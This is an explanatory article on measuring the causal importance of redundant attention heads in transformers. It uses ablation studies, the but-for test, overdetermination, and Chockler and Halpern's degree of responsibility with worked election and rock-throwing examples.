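# The Chockler–Halpern degree of responsibility as a measure for redundant components of neural networks

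## Why is it hard to say how much a redundant component matters?

The degree of responsibility is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a single cause contributed to an outcome. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed it in 2004. A cause gets the value 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. The measure suits outcomes that have more causes than they needed, which trained neural networks seem to produce often. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks arrive at their answers, usually judge a part of a network by disabling it and watching the output. If two parts do the same work, disabling either one alone may barely change the output, and a researcher can easily conclude that neither matters.

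### Heads, logits and ablation

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer a set of attention heads moves information between positions, and an MLP layer (a small feed-forward network) then transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither overwrites the vector. Each adds something to it, so what travels up the stack is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the vector that reaches a given layer at position i as an exact sum:

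x_i = emb(t_i) + pos(i) + Σ_c Δ_c(i)

The first two terms are starting values for the token and its position, and Δ_c(i) is what component c added earlier in the network. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the sum into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction.

Researchers often care about only two tokens. After "The manager", a model should prefer "is" to "are", and the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are" measures how strongly it does. This logit difference is a graded score, but its sign gives a yes-or-no answer to whether the model ranks the right token above the wrong one. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), explains that the final prediction can be split into contributions from individual components because the residual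 stream is a sum. A head's vote is the amount it adds to the logit difference. This split is a simplification, because real models rescale the vector along the way, which the survey's equations omit. Later components also read what earlier ones wrote, so a head affects the answer indirectly through them as well.

Ablating an attention head means rerunning the model with the head's output replaced by a baseline value. The ablation effect is the resulting change in the logit difference or another chosen score. It includes the head's indirect effects, because ablation alters the residual stream itself and so removes the head's influence on everything downstream (*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, 2026).

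The simplest baseline is zero. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally do not consider it principled, except for units that are zero by default. A second option is the head's mean output over a sample of text, which is less likely to put the network in a state it never normally enters, though it still can. Mueller repeats an example in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their mean is the center, a point the pair never occupies. A third option, resampling, substitutes the head's output from another input, often a minimally different one such as "The managers". *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a study of why models state too much confidence in their answers, uses this method. The choice sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared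 zero and mean ablation of the same five heads in Llama-3.1-8B and found average losses of 40.6 and 36.3 on a set of math word problems, a gap smaller than the spread between data samples.

### The but-for test

Ablating one head and checking whether the answer changes is a version of a much older test. In the formulation that the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1973, an event E depends causally on C if E would have occurred with C and would not have occurred without it. Put shortly, C caused E if E would not have happened but for C. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, states the test for a model M made of variables and equations. A variable X is a but-for cause of an outcome φ when φ holds in M and there is some value x such that φ fails once someone sets X to x:

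M ⊨ φ, and for some x, M ⊨ [X ← x] ¬φ

Ablation is slightly narrower than this definition because it tests only the baseline value of x, while the definition allows any value. A component that passes the test is pivotal, meaning that changing it alone changes the outcome, given how everything else is set.

Dyrkolbotn argues that the but-for test misses some causes, though he finds it hard to see how it could be wrong when it does identify one. If Jane and Julie each give Bob a lethal dose of poison, he would still have died had only one of them poisoned him. The test therefore counts neither woman as a cause, even though the poison killed him.

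An appendix to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reproduces the same situation in a toy transformer with one layer and two heads. The network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where x and y are the heads' outputs and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. On the single test input, both heads output 1 and the result is 1. The result stays at 1 if either x or y is set to zero, and drops to 0 only if both are. Since each head is sufficient, an experimenter who ablates them one at a time records an effect of zero for both. None of the three automated search methods in that paper identified both heads. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical study, concludes more generally that unchanged behavior after an intervention does not show that the altered part played no causal role.

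Two arrangements can produce this pattern. One is overdetermination, in which several causes act at once and fewer would have been enough. For example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have shattered it.

In preemption, one cause acts and prevents a second from acting, though the second would have been enough to produce the effect. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it first, so Billy's passes through the place where the bottle stood.

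### Mueller's argument

The rock-throwing example comes from Mueller, who takes it from the philosopher Ned Hall. Mueller argues that interpretability research has adopted the but-for test, which misses simultaneous redundant causes. He writes that such causes are common in neural networks, though they may be rare in daily life. A layer contains many neurons that act in parallel, and some are likely to have similar effects. Engineers can also prune networks or distill them into smaller ones without losing much performance, which would be odd if every part were indispensable.

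His central case is a pair of neurons that both feed a third. Either one alone can drive the third close to its maximum output, where further input adds little, so ablating only one barely changes that output. The two neurons may also have different functions. For example, one might respond to geography terms and the other to political terms, with both feeding a component that predicts country names. On a narrow set of test questions they would look interchangeable, and a search that tests components one at a time would miss both.

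Mueller considers preemption less of a problem, because ordinary ablation finds the first cause and misses only the second, which becomes detectable once the first is removed. But if the second cause takes over completely, ablating the first does not change the output, so ablation misses the first cause too. Mueller cites backup heads, which contribute more when another head is ablated, as a known example of preemption.

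Mueller argues against accepting these misses for the sake of a quick search, because they are not random. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, a method that overlooks redundant parts will give a biased picture of what the network does. He proposes intervening on sets of components and injecting activations as well as removing them, but concedes that testing every combination is infeasible.

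A more serious objection is that the puzzle applies to yes-or-no causation, while networks are continuous. Suppose ten heads each add 0.5 to a logit difference of 5. Removing any one leaves the answer unchanged but lowers the difference to 4.5, which is measurable. Mueller replies that researchers usually keep only the components whose effects exceed a threshold, so the published circuit (the subnetwork they credit with a task) is again a list of causes and non-causes. This is a fair description of common practice, but the threshold creates that problem, and a researcher can avoid it by reporting the graded effects. The puzzle remains when the response is flattened, because the graded effects are then tiny too.

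How much simultaneous overdetermination matters in neural networks is an empirical question. Mueller grants near the end of the paper that several causes of one effect in a network will often be additive, so each makes a measurable difference and can still be found. He also notes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

### Evidence since 2024

Several later experiments fit the additive picture. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) ablated individual features in the small model GPT-2. These features were directions in activation space that an auxiliary network had extracted, and each responded to a particular name. Removing one lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average on the prompts where that name was the right answer. The paper calls the features contributory rather than necessary. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) measures how much a model relies on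 names as a shortcut, and finds influence that is spread across many heads but still detectable in individual ones. The ten most influential heads account for 29% of the summed positive effect and the top twenty for 44%.

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed models that process images and text pictures of, say, a blue strawberry and asked what color a strawberry usually is. They kept the examples that a model answered correctly, 212 of them for Qwen-VL 7B, and then zeroed the outputs of 21 heads identified as supporting the answer from memory. This flipped 68.4% of the answers (about 145) to the color in the picture. In 85.5% of those cases, zeroing any one head alone did not flip the answer, and zeroing the most influential head alone flipped only 9.4% of all answers. Zeroing a single head still cut the correct answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits.

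Mueller was therefore right about the score, but the yes-or-no outcome is still overdetermined. For most of the flipped answers, any 20 of the 21 heads would have preserved the original answer. This is weaker overdetermination than in the case of the two poisoners, because the experiment does not show that any one head would have been enough. Later heads can also respond when an earlier one is missing, so the figures do not separate heads that only add their contributions from heads that compensate for each other. The results also depend on the baseline. When Lietzow and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output under a question about the color in the picture, instead of zeroing it, they recorded per-head flip rates of 26.9 to 74.0% across their models. The pattern does not hold in every model. In PaliGemma 3B, another of the five models, no single head could flip 35.3% of the flipped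 answers, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) found a similar gap between single and joint removal in language models that write the wrong sign in a calculation. No single head changed the wrong sign's lead by more than 0.46 logits, and ablating single heads flipped almost no answers. Removing a selected set of MLP layers together cut the lead by 0.9 to 7.1 logits in three of five models, more than removing random sets of layers did. In Llama, though, a single layer had an effect of up to 3.46 logits.

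Evidence is weaker for the flattened response, in which even the graded effect nearly vanishes. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating one unit that tracks the difference between function words and content words changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since training had spread the feature over many units. However, the network used purpose-built logic units in place of ordinary ones, so the result may not apply to standard networks.

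Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for the pattern in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They sorted the connections between components into AND, OR and ADDER gates. In an OR gate one working input is enough, and in an ADDER gate the inputs sum. Removing one connection from an OR gate barely changed the model's output. This result is suggestive but partly circular, because they had classed connections as OR if they found them by restoration but not by removal. They also found that ADDER gates contribute much more to the output than AND or OR gates, which again favors Mueller's guess that most shared causes add.

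Components can also interact in ways other than redundancy. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, ablating the ten top-ranked components together had a much smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. This is the reverse of the two-head toy, where ablating either head alone has no effect but ablating both has a total effect. We would expect the paper's result if the components depend on each other, since losing one would already do most of the damage.

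For the strawberry answers that no single head could flip, the but-for test returns "no" 21 times. The ablation effects are more informative, but a drop of half a logit matters more when the answer leads by 0.6 than when it leads by 6, and a researcher can't tell from the effect alone how many other heads would have to be removed before this one became pivotal. Chockler and Halpern's measure is based on that number. Can a graded measure designed for overdetermined outcomes do better than ablation on the heads of a real network?

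## How is the degree of responsibility defined?

Causes have to be identified before they can be graded, and the but-for test misses some whenever an outcome has more causes than it needed. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) therefore starts from a more permissive definition of cause, which Halpern had developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Roughly, something is a cause if the outcome depends on it or would have depended on it had some other facts been different. The degree of responsibility then depends on how many facts would have to be different.

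### Structural causal models

Both definitions apply to a structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations that specify how some variables depend on others. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018), a later review of this work, uses a forest fire as an example. L is 1 if lightning strikes, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. If either one alone can start the fire, the equation is FF = max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is FF = min(L, MD).

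Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, and here they determine whether lightning strikes and whether the arsonist drops the match. The other variables (L, MD and FF) are endogenous, which means that the model's equations set their values. A context u assigns a value to every exogenous variable. Halpern restricts the discussion to models without loops, in which no variable influences itself through others. In such a model, the equations have exactly one solution for each context, and working through them in order gives that solution.

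The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. L and MD determine FF, but forcing FF to 1 by some other route, such as a volcano, has no effect on L or MD. This asymmetry is what makes interventions possible. To intervene on a variable, one deletes its equation, puts a fixed value in its place, leaves every other equation alone and solves the model again. In symbols,

(M, u) ⊨ [MD ← 0] FF = 1

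means that in model M and context u, the forest would still burn if someone prevented the match from dropping. If lightning also strikes, the statement is true in the dry forest and false in the wet one.

Only endogenous variables can be causes. If a model of the fire has no variable for oxygen, oxygen cannot be a cause in that model, however necessary it was. Whether something counts as a cause therefore depends on the model, and two people who accept the same definition can still disagree because they use different models. Halpern regards this as an advantage, since many arguments about causes are about which model describes the case better.

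### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Let φ be the outcome, and let X be the variable whose actual value x is the candidate cause. In the version of the definition that Chockler and Halpern use, X = x is a cause of φ in model M and context u if three conditions, AC1 to AC3, hold.

**AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.

**AC2.** The endogenous variables split into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and there are values x′ for X and w′ for W such that

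(a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ, and

(b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z*] φ for every subset Z′ of the variables in Z other than X, where z* stands for their actual values.

**AC3.** X is minimal: if X is a group of variables, no smaller part of it satisfies AC2.

AC1 requires that the cause and the outcome both happened. AC3 requires that the cause include nothing unnecessary. Without it, if Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, "Suzy threw and sneezed" would also count as a cause. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved that, under this version of the definition, AC3 always reduces a cause to a single variable, such as one voter's vote or one person's throw.

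Part (a) of AC2 is the but-for test with one relaxation. The tester may set the variables in W to any values before changing X, and this setting is called the contingency. If both lightning and the match were present in the dry forest, the fire did not depend on the match, but it does depend on the match under the contingency that no lightning strikes. The variables in Z carry the influence of X to the outcome, and they respond to the changes according to their equations.

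Part (a) alone is too permissive, because a drastic enough contingency can make the outcome depend on things that had nothing to do with it. Part (b) therefore requires that, with the contingency still in place and X returned to its actual value, the outcome occurs no matter which variables in Z are also reset to their actual values. If it does not occur, the contingency has created a path from X to the outcome that was not active in the actual case.

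Halpern and Pearl tightened part (b) in 2005 after Pearl and Mark Hopkins found an example in which the original wording gave a doubtful answer. The updated condition must also hold when the tester moves only some of the variables in W (Halpern 2015, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*). The change does not affect the examples that follow.

### From causes to degrees

Definition 3.2 in Chockler and Halpern's paper builds the degree of responsibility directly on AC2. If X = x is not a cause of φ, its degree is 0. If it is a cause, its degree is

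dr((M, u), X = x, φ) = 1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of variables in W whose values under the contingency differ from their actual values. The minimum runs over every split into Z and W and every setting that satisfies AC2.

The number k counts only the variables in W that are changed from their actual values, so it can be smaller than the size of W. If a tester puts twenty variables into W, holds nineteen of them at their actual values and changes one, k is 1. Freezing a variable, which means holding it at its actual value while something upstream of it changes, does not increase k. This makes no difference in an election, where one person's vote has no effect on another's and there is nothing to freeze, but it matters a great deal when one cause keeps another from acting.

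A pivotal cause needs no contingency, so k = 0 and its degree is 1. Other causes have a degree of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, with none between 1/2 and 1.

Suppose that lightning strikes and the match drops. Both are causes of the fire in the dry forest and in the wet forest. The plain notion of cause therefore does not distinguish the two cases, but the degree of responsibility does. Each cause has degree 1 in the wet forest, where the fire needs both, and degree 1/2 in the dry forest, where either is enough. If each head's output can only be 0 or 1, the two-head toy transformer from the previous section has the structure of the dry forest, so each head has degree 1/2 even though its ablation effect is zero.

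### Two elections

Chockler and Halpern's leading example is an election with eleven voters and two candidates, Mr. B and Mr. G. The variable X_i is 1 if voter i votes for Mr. B, and the outcome variable O is 1 if Mr. B gets at least six votes.

Suppose Mr. B wins 11–0. Changing voter 1's vote makes it 10–1, so voter 1 is not pivotal. If four of the other voters had voted against Mr. B, the count would have been 7–4, and he would still have won 6–5 if voter 1 had switched too. With five changes the count is 6–5, and Mr. B loses if voter 1 switches. Part (b) also holds, because Mr. B wins 6–5 when voter 1 votes for him. The smallest number of changes is therefore 5, and each of the eleven voters has degree 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6.

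If Mr. B wins 6–5, each of his six supporters can overturn the result alone, so each has degree 1. The five people who voted for Mr. G have degree 0. Moving one of their votes to Mr. B can never make him lose, so AC2(a) fails for every contingency.

If the winner has v votes and needs q to win, each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1/(v − q + 1) for the win. An 8–3 win gives 1/3, and the 1001–0 win that Chockler and Halpern mention gives 1/501.

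The voters' degrees of responsibility add up to 11/6 in the unanimous election and to 6 in the close one, so they are not shares of a fixed total. Halpern remarks in the review that the degree does not behave like a probability at all. Dividing credit for an outcome among its causes requires a different measure.

The degree of responsibility also doesn't depend on the size of the electorate. The only voter in a 1–0 election and a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election both have degree 1, though the second might fairly say that 99 others voted the same way. Chockler and Halpern raise this case and concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They mention the Shapley value, an average from game theory, as a possible way to distinguish the two voters. They also set moral responsibility aside, because the definition doesn't consider what anyone intended or could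 have done instead.

### Suzy and Billy

The two rock-throwing cases, one with simultaneous hits and one in which Suzy's rock arrives first, need different models.

If Suzy and Billy hit the bottle simultaneously, the model needs only three variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), with BS = max(ST, BT). Changing BT from 1 to 0 makes Suzy's throw pivotal. This is one change, so her degree of responsibility is 1/2, and by symmetry so is Billy's.

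This model cannot represent the fact that Suzy's rock arrived first, because it treats the throwers identically. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a variable for each hit:

- SH = ST (Suzy's rock hits if she throws it)
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0 (Billy's rock hits if he throws and hers does not)
- BS = max(SH, BH)

When both throw, SH = 1 and BH = 0.

Billy's throw is not a cause in this model, so its degree of responsibility is 0. The natural contingency is that Suzy does not throw. The bottle then shatters if Billy throws and stays whole if he doesn't, which satisfies part (a). But BH lies on the path from Billy's throw to the bottle, so part (b) requires the bottle to shatter even when BH is reset to its actual value, 0. It doesn't shatter, because neither rock hits it. Moving BH into W does not help, since fixing BH cuts the only route by which Billy's throw could affect the bottle.

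Suzy's throw is a cause, but the paper gives her degree of responsibility as 1/2 in the introduction and as 1 in Example 3.4.

In the introduction, the contingency is that Billy does not throw. This changes BT from 1 to 0, and one change gives a degree of 1/2. But Definition 3.2 uses the contingency with the fewest changes, and another contingency requires none. If BT and BH are in W and keep their actual values, Billy throws and his rock does not hit. If Suzy then does not throw, her rock does not hit either, and the bottle stays whole. Her throw is therefore pivotal with k = 0, and her degree of responsibility is 1.

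The cheaper contingency is odd, because it combines three things that do not fit together: Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and Billy's rock misses an intact bottle. The story stipulates that his aim is perfect. Chockler and Halpern therefore bring in a refinement from Halpern and Pearl, which allows only certain settings as contingencies. If the modeler disallows this one, the cheapest contingency left is that Billy does not throw, and Suzy's degree returns to 1/2. The introduction's value is thus correct under the refinement and wrong under Definition 3.2 as it stands. (The discussion section of the preprint offers a third version, "0 or 1/2", which must be a slip, since Suzy's throw is a cause either way and no cause has degree 0.)

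The choice affects whether the degree reveals redundancy in cases of preemption. In their introduction, Chockler and Halpern describe the degree as measuring, to some extent, whether there are other potential causes. A value of 1/2 for Suzy does this because it reflects that Billy was ready, but the literal reading of Definition 3.2 gives her 1, which she would also get if Billy had stayed at home.

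### Reasonable and unreasonable contingencies

A second example supports restricting contingencies. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee anyway, and the victim drinks it and survives. By the definition above, the antidote is a cause of the survival, because survival depends on the antidote under the contingency that the assassin poisons the coffee.

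That seems wrong, but Halpern points out in his review that the equations are the same as for the dry forest. Either "no poison" or "antidote" is enough for survival, just as either lightning or the match is enough for the fire. Any definition based only on the equations must therefore treat the antidote and the match alike. Halpern concludes that a model needs more than equations, and in work with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock he adds an ordering of possible worlds by how normal they are. A contingency counts only if the world that results from it, with X changed as well, is at least as normal as the actual one. His restatement of the degree of responsibility includes the same condition, so Suzy's value depends on whether the modeler thinks a sure shot like Billy could miss.

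Halpern also warns of the main danger, which is that a modeler who can rank worlds freely can rule out any causal claim by ranking the actual world above all the worlds that would support it. He replies that psychology and law have identified much of what people treat as normal, including what happens often, what morality requires and what convention prescribes. That reply is reasonable for examples about assassins and doctors, but of the three, only statistical frequency has an obvious meaning for the internal state of a machine.

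### Other ways to turn changes into a number

The formula 1/(k + 1) is one choice among several, and Halpern calls the definition naive. One alternative is 1/2^k, which falls faster as k grows. It would give each voter in an 11–0 vote a degree of 1/32 instead of 1/6, while pivotal causes would still have degree 1.

Another alternative weights the variables. Chockler and Halpern suggest

wt(X) / (wt(W) + wt(X)),

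where wt(W) is the total weight of the variables that have to change, chosen to be as small as possible. They motivate it with a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. They put both people's degree at 1/2 and suggest that the first should bear more of the responsibility. The arithmetic does not bear this out. Removing either load alone saves the porch, so both people are pivotal, both have degree 1, and with no other variable to change the weighted formula also gives 1 to both. The weights do help if the porch can bear only 50 pounds. Each load is then enough to bring it down, the unweighted degree is 1/2 for both, and weighting by pounds gives 0.9 and 0.1.

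Weighting voters by the number of votes they control does not always match intuitions about responsibility. Suppose one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, and both support Mr. B, while a third voter opposes him with 10. Mr. B wins 11–10 and needs both blocks. Halpern expects many people to agree that both supporters deserve degree 1, although one block is almost three times as large.

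Halpern also uses blocks of votes to show how much the degree of responsibility depends on the values a variable can take. Without the third voter, Mr. B wins 11–0 with blocks of 8 and 3. If each voter must cast the whole block for one candidate, the voter with 8 is pivotal and the voter with 3 is not a cause, because the smaller block can't change the outcome however the larger one is cast. If voters may split their blocks, the voter with 3 becomes pivotal when the voter with 8 splits 4–4, and so has degree 1/2. The degree changes even though the actual vote is the same, because the second model allows more alternatives to that vote.

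A third proposal is to count how many different changes would make a cause pivotal. The larger voter could have split the block in eight other ways, and three of them (3–5, 4–4 and 5–3) make the smaller voter pivotal, which suggests a degree of 3/8. Some psychological evidence supports this direction. Halpern cites experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which people assigned responsibility roughly as the original definition does, and a later study in which they and Ro'i Zultan argued that people also consider how many ways a cause could become pivotal.

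### Degree of blame

Up to this point the calculation has assumed that everyone knows the equations and the context. Rosenberg and Glymour, in *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, describe theories of this kind as guides for circumstances in which almost everything else is known. For cases in which the facts are uncertain, Chockler and Halpern define a second quantity, the degree of blame. It is the expected degree of responsibility:

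db = Σ dr((M_{X←x}, u), X = x, φ) · Pr(M, u)

The sum is over every pair of a model and a context that an agent considers possible before acting, and Pr is the probability the agent gives to each pair. M_{X←x} is the model in which the agent has performed the action.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets and the other nine hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. Each marksman thought he had a 1/10 chance of holding the live rifle, so each has degree of blame 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullets had been certain that he had blanks, he would have responsibility 1 and blame 0.

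Suzy's uncertainty can cover the order of events as well. Suppose that before throwing she considers four possibilities equally likely:

- Billy has already shattered the bottle, which gives her throw degree 0.
- The rocks will hit together, which gives it 1/2.
- Her rock will hit first, which gives it 1, or 1/2 if the modeler disallows the contingency in which Billy misses.
- Billy will not throw, which gives it 1.

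Her degree of blame is the average, 5/8, or 1/2 with the stricter contingencies.

Blame can be computed from probabilities other than the agent's actual beliefs. A court may ask what a doctor should have known about a drug's side effects, and use the beliefs the doctor would have had after checking. Halpern also allows objective probabilities and statistical information. The formula can therefore be used for systems without beliefs, because an average of the degree of responsibility over a sample of cases has the same form.

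### The modified definition

Halpern simplified the definition of cause in 2015. His starting point was how people argue about Suzy and Billy. To show that her throw was the cause, they point to what happened, which is that her rock hit the bottle and his did not. They do not need to imagine that Billy stayed at home. In the modified definition, the tester may therefore freeze other variables at their actual values but may not move them. AC1 and AC3 stay as they were, and one condition replaces both parts of AC2:

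**AC2(aᵐ).** There is a set W of variables, with actual values w, and a setting x′ of X such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

Part (b) becomes unnecessary because, when every variable in W has its actual value, returning X to its actual value restores the actual case, where the outcome occurred. Together, the set W, its values w and the alternative setting x′ form what Halpern calls a witness to the causal claim.

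The witness for Suzy's throw freezes BH at 0. Changing ST to 0 then leaves the bottle unbroken, so her throw is a cause on its own. The same contingency gave her degree 1 in Example 3.4, and the modified definition is designed to permit it.

In the unanimous election, a single vote is no longer a cause, because changing it while the other ten votes keep their actual values only makes the count 10–1. Each group of six votes is a cause, because changing all six defeats Mr. B and changing only five does not. Halpern calls an individual vote in such a group part of a cause, and he observes that the things people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in this sense. Similarly, when both rocks hit at once, the cause is the pair of throws.

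The three definitions agree in the simple cases. Halpern proves that a but-for cause is a cause under all of them. He also proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the original and updated definitions. Billy's throw is not a cause under the original definition when Suzy's rock hits first, so it cannot be part of a cause under the modified definition.

### Responsibility under the modified definition

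Definition 3.2 does not carry over unchanged, because it counts variables that have moved and the modified definition moves nothing outside the cause itself. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision*, a study of how to assign responsibility among several decision-makers, credit Halpern's 2016 book with adapting the degree to the later definitions. They state a version that works with any definition of cause. An agent's degree is the largest value of

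m / (|A| + |W|)

over all causes A and their contingencies W, where m is the number of the agent's own actions in A. If each agent has a single action, the degree is one over the size of the cause plus the size of the contingency, with both as small as possible. Under the modified definition the contingency is the frozen set.

When the vote is 11–0, the smallest cause that contains voter 1's vote is a group of six votes. The other five votes do not change when these six do, so none has to be frozen. The degree is 1/(6 + 0) = 1/6, as before. The old calculation added voter 1 to the five other voters who had to change first, while the new one includes all six votes in the cause.

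When Suzy's rock hits first, the cause consists only of her throw and the frozen set contains only BH, so her degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

| Case | Definition 3.2 | Definition 3.2 without unreasonable contingencies | Restated for the modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each voter at 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Each winning voter at 6–5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each thrower, rocks hit together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
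| Suzy, her rock hits first | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Billy, Suzy's rock hits first | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suzy's degree is 1/2 in both of the last two columns, but for different reasons. In the middle column, the contingency in which Billy throws and misses is not allowed, so Billy's throw has to change. In the last column, that contingency is allowed, but holding BH at its actual value now counts toward the total. Her degree is lower because of this counting rule and not because of the modified definition of cause, which would still give her 1 if only the variables in the cause were counted.

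The two remedies do not combine well. If a modeler uses the modified definition and also disallows the contingency in which Billy misses, Suzy's throw has no witness and is no longer a cause on its own. Changing both throws still saves the bottle, so the two throws together become a minimal cause, and Billy's throw gets degree 1/2 even though his rock never hit the bottle.

Counting frozen variables also has a drawback, which Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate with another poisoning. An assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always takes the second if the water is still clean. He poisons it at the first opportunity, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. To show that the first act was a cause, the tester has to freeze the second at "does not poison", which makes the assassin's degree 1/2. If he had been disposed to poison the water only at the first opportunity,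 nothing would need freezing and his degree would be 1. His readiness to try again therefore halves his responsibility, even though he does the same thing in both cases. Triantafyllou and colleagues consider this perverse and propose not counting an agent's own frozen actions, which raises the assassin's degree back to 1. If the second poisoner is a different person, the frozen action still counts, and the first poisoner's degree stays at 1/2.

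## What must be fixed before the measure applies to a network?

Elections are easy to turn into causal models, because a voter has two or three options and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Other cases require more decisions. In one version of the rock-throwing story, Chockler and Halpern give the variable for Billy's throw a third value so that he can throw extra hard. A researcher modeling a transformer can read the equations off the code but has to decide nearly everything else, including what values a head may take, what counts as the outcome, which parts count as separate variables and which prompt to run. Each decision can change a head's degree of responsibility, sometimes from 0 to 1.

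### Allowed values

A head's output is a vector of real numbers, and Definition 3.2 lets a variable take any value in its range. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, reads part (a) of AC2 as a contrastive condition. On this reading, it requires only that some alternative value would undo the outcome, and for a head such a value nearly always exists.

Suppose the outcome is that the model ranks the right token above the wrong one. Let w be the difference between the two tokens' vectors in the unembedding matrix, and let o be the head's output at the last position. If we ignore indirect effects and rescaling, the head's vote is the dot product w · o. Let D be the logit difference, and subtract t times w from the head's output. The new logit difference is

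D′ = D − t‖w‖²

which is negative as soon as t > D/‖w‖². Changing this one head has flipped the answer, so k = 0 and its degree is 1.

The argument still holds in more realistic settings. A head can write only to a small subspace of the residual stream, but the tester can use the projection of w onto that subspace, unless it is zero. Rescaling divides the vector by a positive number, which does not change the sign of the logit difference, apart from the effect of small constants that some models add. If the head is in an early layer, the change also affects later layers and the formula is no longer exact, but a tester who may use any vector of any size will still rarely fail. The clear exceptions are heads with no path to the answer, such as a last-layer head writing at an earlier token position.

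Nearly every head therefore gets degree 1, including heads that favor the wrong token, because the tester can make them favor it more. Mr. G's supporters in the 6–5 election, by contrast, had degree 0 because nobody could vote against Mr. B twice. Halpern's modified definition doesn't help, because it also counts every but-for cause.

One remedy is to allow only reasonable settings, as Chockler and Halpern do when they exclude Billy's miss. *Causes and Explanations*, where Halpern and Pearl present their definition, describes Fred, who loses a finger to a factory machine and has it sewn back on. The accident isn't a cause of his having a working finger a month later. But if the model includes a loan shark who might have been waiting outside to cut off the finger for good, the accident becomes a cause, because it would have sent Fred to the hospital before the loan shark could reach him. Halpern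 and Pearl let the modeler exclude the loan shark as fanciful, and a vector a thousand times longer than anything a head normally produces seems just as fanciful.

If the only allowed values were outputs that the head produces on some real text, the head's degree would depend partly on how much text the researcher had collected. The definition uses the most damaging allowed value, and a larger collection can only add candidates, so k can fall but never rise as the collection grows.

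Another remedy is to exclude any contingency that is less normal than the actual case. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) has an early form of this rule. If "normal" means "frequent", the rule is too strict for a network. A run in which someone has replaced several heads' outputs is less normal than an ordinary run on an ordinary prompt, so no contingency would qualify and every head would get degree 0. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) proposes a more flexible approach, ranking causes by the normality of their best witness. A head that could flip the answer with a fairly ordinary output would then rank above one that needed a bizarre output. However, this orders the heads but no longer counts how many other heads have to change.

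The simplest solution is to give each head two possible values, its actual output on the prompt and one baseline. Ablating a head then lowers the logit difference by a definite amount, and the head is pivotal only if this flips the answer. Otherwise its degree of responsibility depends on how many other heads must be ablated first, which is the number the measure is based on.

### The baseline and the threshold

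The choice of baseline still matters. Suppose that after "The manager" each of ten heads adds 1 to the lead of "is" over "are", and the rest of the network subtracts 2.4. Suppose also that these contributions simply add up, so that "is" leads by 7.6.

If the baseline is zero, ablating seven heads leaves a lead of 0.6, and ablating an eighth head changes it to −0.4. A head becomes pivotal only after seven others are ablated, so each has degree 1/8.

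If the baseline is each head's output on "The managers", ablating a head might change its vote from 1 to −1. Each ablation then lowers the vote total by 2, four ablations are enough to flip the answer, and each head's degree of responsibility is 1/4.

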